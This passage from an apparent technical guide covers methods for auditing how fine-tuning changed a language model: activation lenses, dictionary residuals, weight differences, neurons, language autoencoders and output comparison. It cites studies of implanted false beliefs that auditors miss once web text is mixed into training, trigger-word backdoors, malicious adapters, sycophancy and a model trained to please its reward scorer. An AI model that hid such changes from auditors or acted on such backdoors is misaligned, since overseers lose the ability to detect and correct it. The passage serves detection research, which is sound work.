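One of their experiments suggests that this effect is strong. They compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training, so δ included all the changes from chat training as well as those from the false facts. The agents' grades didn't fall significantly across the five false facts and two models tested. Fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of documents about one subject had a clearer effect on these tokens than all of chat training.

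The most important test for an auditor is the one in which the researchers mixed web text into the fine-tuning data, adding up to 80,000 web texts to the 40,000 documents. With equal numbers of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. With twice as many web texts as documents, steered replies were about as unlike the fine-tuning data as unsteered replies, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. The mixing weakened belief in the false facts much less in the Qwen and Gemma models than in Llama 3.2 1B. An auditor using the lens can therefore find little or no trace of a false belief that a developer has trained into a model.

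Training on fewer documents also weakened the traces, but it again weakened the false facts somewhat. The researchers found partly detectable traces in models adapted to a broader domain, such as a professional field. They conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones when testing tools like this. The same concern applies to tests of dictionaries. Delta-Crosscoder found all ten of its targets in models of the same kinds, but the lens did about as well on most of them, so finding those may not have required a dictionary.

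The lens has a further limitation in the flattery case. A change that depends on a user disputing a correct answer will contribute nothing to the average over the first five tokens of web pages, because no user has disputed anything there. Averaging δ over the tokens that follow a user's objection would probably work much better, but the auditor would first have to suspect the right behaviour.

### Searching the part that a dictionary missed

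If an auditor has already trained a dictionary, the part of δ that it missed is available on every token. For any of the tools discussed earlier, this residual is

δ − δ̂

where δ̂ is the dictionary's approximation. The auditor can search the residual in at least four ways.

**Principal components.** These are the perpendicular directions along which the residual is largest on average. They are the eigenvectors of

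S = E[(δ − δ̂)(δ − δ̂)ᵀ]

in order of eigenvalue. It is better not to subtract the average first, since this would hide a constant shift. In the running example, the residual has an average squared size of 0.18, of which 0.02 lies along the flattery direction. If the other 0.16 is spread evenly over 2,000 directions, each has 0.00008 and the flattery direction comes first by a factor of 250. If 0.15 of it lies along three directions for the length and layout of replies, flattery comes fourth. The auditor then has to interpret each component, by reading the tokens on which it is largest, translating it with Patchscope or steering with it.

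A large component shows that the dictionary missed something simple, but the component may come from the dictionary's own error. For example, a latent that crosses its threshold can leave a long vector along its own direction in the residual, so a component that closely matches an existing latent is suspect. If no component stands out, the auditor can rule out a large, simple change on those texts, but not a rare change or one spread over hundreds of directions. Chopra's study of Gemma 3 1B used principal components on fine-tuned models, but applied them to the whole of δ after subtracting its average.

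A probe is a simple classifier, which here would predict from the residual whether fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour in a conversation. The auditor could collect conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer, and label each by whether only the fine-tuned model keeps its answer or both models do. Every conversation should contain an objection, because otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising objections instead of the change in behaviour. The probe also needs testing on new conversations, because a linear probe with 2,000 inputs can usually fit any labelling of 200 examples perfectly.

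If a probe succeeds on the residual, the residual contains information related to the behaviour, but the model may not use it. Failure is informative only if the same kind of probe succeeds on the whole of δ. If it succeeds on δ and δ̂ but fails on the residual, the dictionary has probably captured whatever the probe relies on. If it fails on all three, there may be too few examples, or the information may not be linear. Nghiem and colleagues used seven trait directions to monitor fine-tuning. Their monitor also predicts behaviour from activation differences, but it uses the average shift rather than what a dictionary left out.

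**Steering with the residual alone.** This is the most direct test of whether the missed part causes the behaviour. The auditor adds the residual to the original model's activations on every token, lets the model write its replies and counts how often it gives in to pressure. It helps to do the same with δ̂, and to check beforehand that adding the whole of δ produces the new behaviour. If it doesn't, the change acts mainly through other layers. If it does, there are four possible outcomes:

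| Adding δ̂ produces the new behaviour | Adding the residual produces it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The dictionary captured the change |
| No | Yes | The dictionary missed the change |
| Yes | Yes | Each part contains enough of the change |
| No | No | The behaviour needs both parts, or the hybrid activations disrupt the model |

It is quite possible that neither part has a visible effect alone. For example, the model might stop flattering only once its activation has moved 0.8 along some direction, while each part moves it 0.5. Testing larger multiples of each part would reveal this. A positive result also needs a control, such as residuals from unrelated tokens, because any large enough disturbance can make a model less agreeable.

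Minder and colleagues ran a version of this test on Gemma by adding only what their crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and later work repeated it with a difference SAE. Both experiments measured next-token predictions after chat training, so an auditor can't infer from them how the test performs on a single narrow behaviour.

An auditor can also train a second SAE on the residual. In the example, flattery makes up one fiftieth of δ but one ninth of the residual, so it has a much better chance of getting a latent. A latent that is active after users' objections and changes the behaviour when steered would be good evidence of a missed change. Finding no such latent is weak evidence that nothing was missed, since the second SAE may fail for the same reasons as the first. The boosting method described earlier trains a second SAE on ordinary errors in a chosen domain, and the auditor would apply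 the same idea to a difference.

These searches take little compute compared with training a crosscoder, but they all depend on the conversations used. If those conversations don't trigger the changed behaviour, the change is absent from δ and therefore from the residual.

### Comparing the weights

The weights don't depend on any text. If θ_b and θ_f are the complete lists of the two models' weights, then

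θ_f = θ_b + Δθ

exactly, and nothing about the fine-tuning can be missing from Δθ. Nor is there a reconstruction error when an auditor works out what a changed weight matrix does to a given input. If a matrix goes from W_b to W_f = W_b + ΔW, and its input goes from h_b to h_f = h_b + Δh, its output changes by

ΔW h_b + W_b Δh + ΔW Δh

The first term is the effect of the new weights on the old input, the second passes on changes from earlier layers, and the third combines the two. Δθ is hard to interpret because it can contain billions of numbers, most of them small, and no single one corresponds to a behavior such as flattering the user less.

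In November 2026, researchers tested whether a language model could read such numbers. Takehi and colleagues at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra, given a small network's weights as text, could often say what the network had been trained to do. But it failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two Gemma 3 270M models was sycophantic. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 on three new pairs. Both models in each pair trained on the same questions, in which a user suggests an answer. One learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the suggestion.

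Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts. It had a Python session for analysing the weights but could not run the models. It worked out how strongly each attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) would copy answer labels such as A to D, and chose the model whose late heads copied them more. Claude had only two attempts at each pair and named the same head both times, so the evidence is closer to three correct answers out of three, which someone guessing would get one time in eight. The heads that Claude named failed Kundu's test of whether they attend much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Claude could see attention patterns on prompts it had written, all the heads it named passed.

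Kundu points out that the task made the difference unusually visible, because the sycophantic models only had to copy a label. Claude also had the models' vocabulary and compared two models trained in opposite directions. An auditor comparing a model before and after varied training against flattery would have no labels to look for.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, ran a harder version at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra could open files containing the weights but couldn't run code. It had to identify which of two small language models had been poisoned to write gibberish after a trigger word. When the poison was present throughout training, Astra was right in 10 of 10 runs. When the poison was added through a little extra training of the clean model, Astra was right in 7 of 10. Guessing would do at least that well about one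 time in six. The researchers think the second case is harder because the two models differ only by small changes spread across all the weights. An auditor comparing a model before and after fine-tuning faces the same situation.

Astra also received pairs of adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. It identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases when one adapter made the model lie or run a scam and the other gave it a harmless personality. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor instead, Astra did no better than chance. It never found a trigger or described the bad behaviour in any of these tests, and some of its reasons were wrong. For example, it mostly concluded that the models poisoned by extra training had learned to stop writing early.

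Two other papers suggest that the method currently works only within narrow limits. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the observed reading as "local arithmetic plus priors". According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457 weights.

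Training an adapter to describe weight changes may work better than asking a general model to do it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter on many artificial weight changes with known descriptions. When the researchers attach the adapter to a compatible fine-tuned model, the model describes how it has changed. They demonstrate this on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts, and call both demonstrations proofs of concept. Unlike the weight change itself, the description is incomplete, and an auditor would still have to check it.

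A simpler option is to measure Δθ along a known direction. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other:

w = (θ_+ − θ_b) − (θ_− − θ_b) = θ_+ − θ_−

Adding or removing w changes traits such as sycophancy. The researchers have preliminary evidence that such directions can also detect a worrying trait during training, without needing a prompt that makes the model misbehave. For flattery, the auditor would check whether Δθ points against w. This check, like measuring the captured share along a chosen direction, can find only what the auditor thought to look for.

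### Comparing the model's own neurons

Neurons are another way to describe a change completely. In each layer, a block called the MLP computes a strength a_i for every neuron and adds up the neurons' output directions v_i, each multiplied by its strength. Fine-tuning therefore changes the block's output by

Σ (a_i^f v_i^f − a_i^b v_i^b)

where the sum is over all the neurons. This is exact, because the neurons are the parts the model actually computes with and nobody had to learn an approximation. It covers only the MLPs, so an auditor has to treat changes in the attention heads separately.

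Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable, each responding to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes that view in *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. In extracts quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole seems to be either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's activity.) He argues that most apparent mixtures are related ideas that grew out of one another. For example, one neuron came to respond to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

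If he is right, an auditor could list the neurons whose activity changed and read their descriptions, with no reconstruction error. But several researchers have reservations. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. Mowshowitz adds that the widely shared jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% is a 2023 result for GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata's new figure for that model is about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The technical paper behind the essay had not appeared when these accounts were written.

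Another of Nanda's objections matters more for small changes. He worries that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does can't guarantee that they understand all of it, because a neuron that looks harmless may do something different in combination with others. Fine-tuning could also spread a change across many neurons. Suppose a change of length 1 comes in equal parts from 10,000 neurons whose output directions are perpendicular. Each contributes a length of 0.01. A list of these contributions would be complete, and every neuron on it might have a clear name, but each contribution would be too small to notice. A dictionary might represent the same change with a single latent, which is the reason for accepting its error.

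Cammarata's 90% figure also refers only to each neuron's main function. It excludes weak activity and minor secondary functions, and a small fine-tuning change could consist almost entirely of these.

### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation with a paragraph of English instead of a list of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced them. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training scores the pair on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

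An NLA therefore has a reconstruction error, like an SAE. Anthropic's version explained about 75% of the variance, and a smaller replication in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* explained 70%. A small δ could be lost in the unexplained variance as easily as in an SAE's error. An auditor who compared the descriptions of x_b and x_f might find them identical, or find meaningless differences in wording.

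The descriptions also contain invented details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that they got general topics right about 64%, but specific quotes or numbers only 24%, of the time. Even so, NLAs helped in a test where agents had to explain what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to please the automatic system that scores answers during training. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the agents identified this tendency in 12% of runs. With SAEs or conversation alone, they almost never did. This success rate is low for a strong flaw, but it shows that an imperfect reconstruction can still contain the relevant part.

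### Comparing only the outputs

An auditor can also ignore the internals and compare what the two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (February 2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, both using two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, and the method then groups these notes and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives riskier advice". In the other, a third model processes all the answers, and the hypotheses come from the latents in its SAE that are active more often on one model's answers. The SAE describes only the text of the answers, so the study does not test crosscoders or other tools that examine the two models' internals.

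On 500 new prompts, the hypotheses from the two methods were about equally accurate and interesting, and applied about equally often. Those from the SAE tended to concern particular words and symbols, while those from the language model described behaviour more generally. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the SAE method reported more of the characters that make up tables, and the language model method reported more tables. Both methods identified the harmful advice of a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, though it appeared in only 3.4% of cases. Only the language model method detected that this Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of about 496 tokens to 68.

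Both methods failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. They detected real side effects, such as shorter and sometimes broken answers, but missed the assumption because it was never stated in the model's answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

Output comparison has no reconstruction error, but it can miss a behaviour that the prompts rarely elicit. If the change in flattery appears in one conversation in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. An auditor can make it more likely to appear by choosing prompts in which users push back on correct answers. Output comparison needs no training or access to activations, so it makes sense to do it before training any dictionary. It also makes sense to keep the conversations in which the models differ for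 the tests on the residual.
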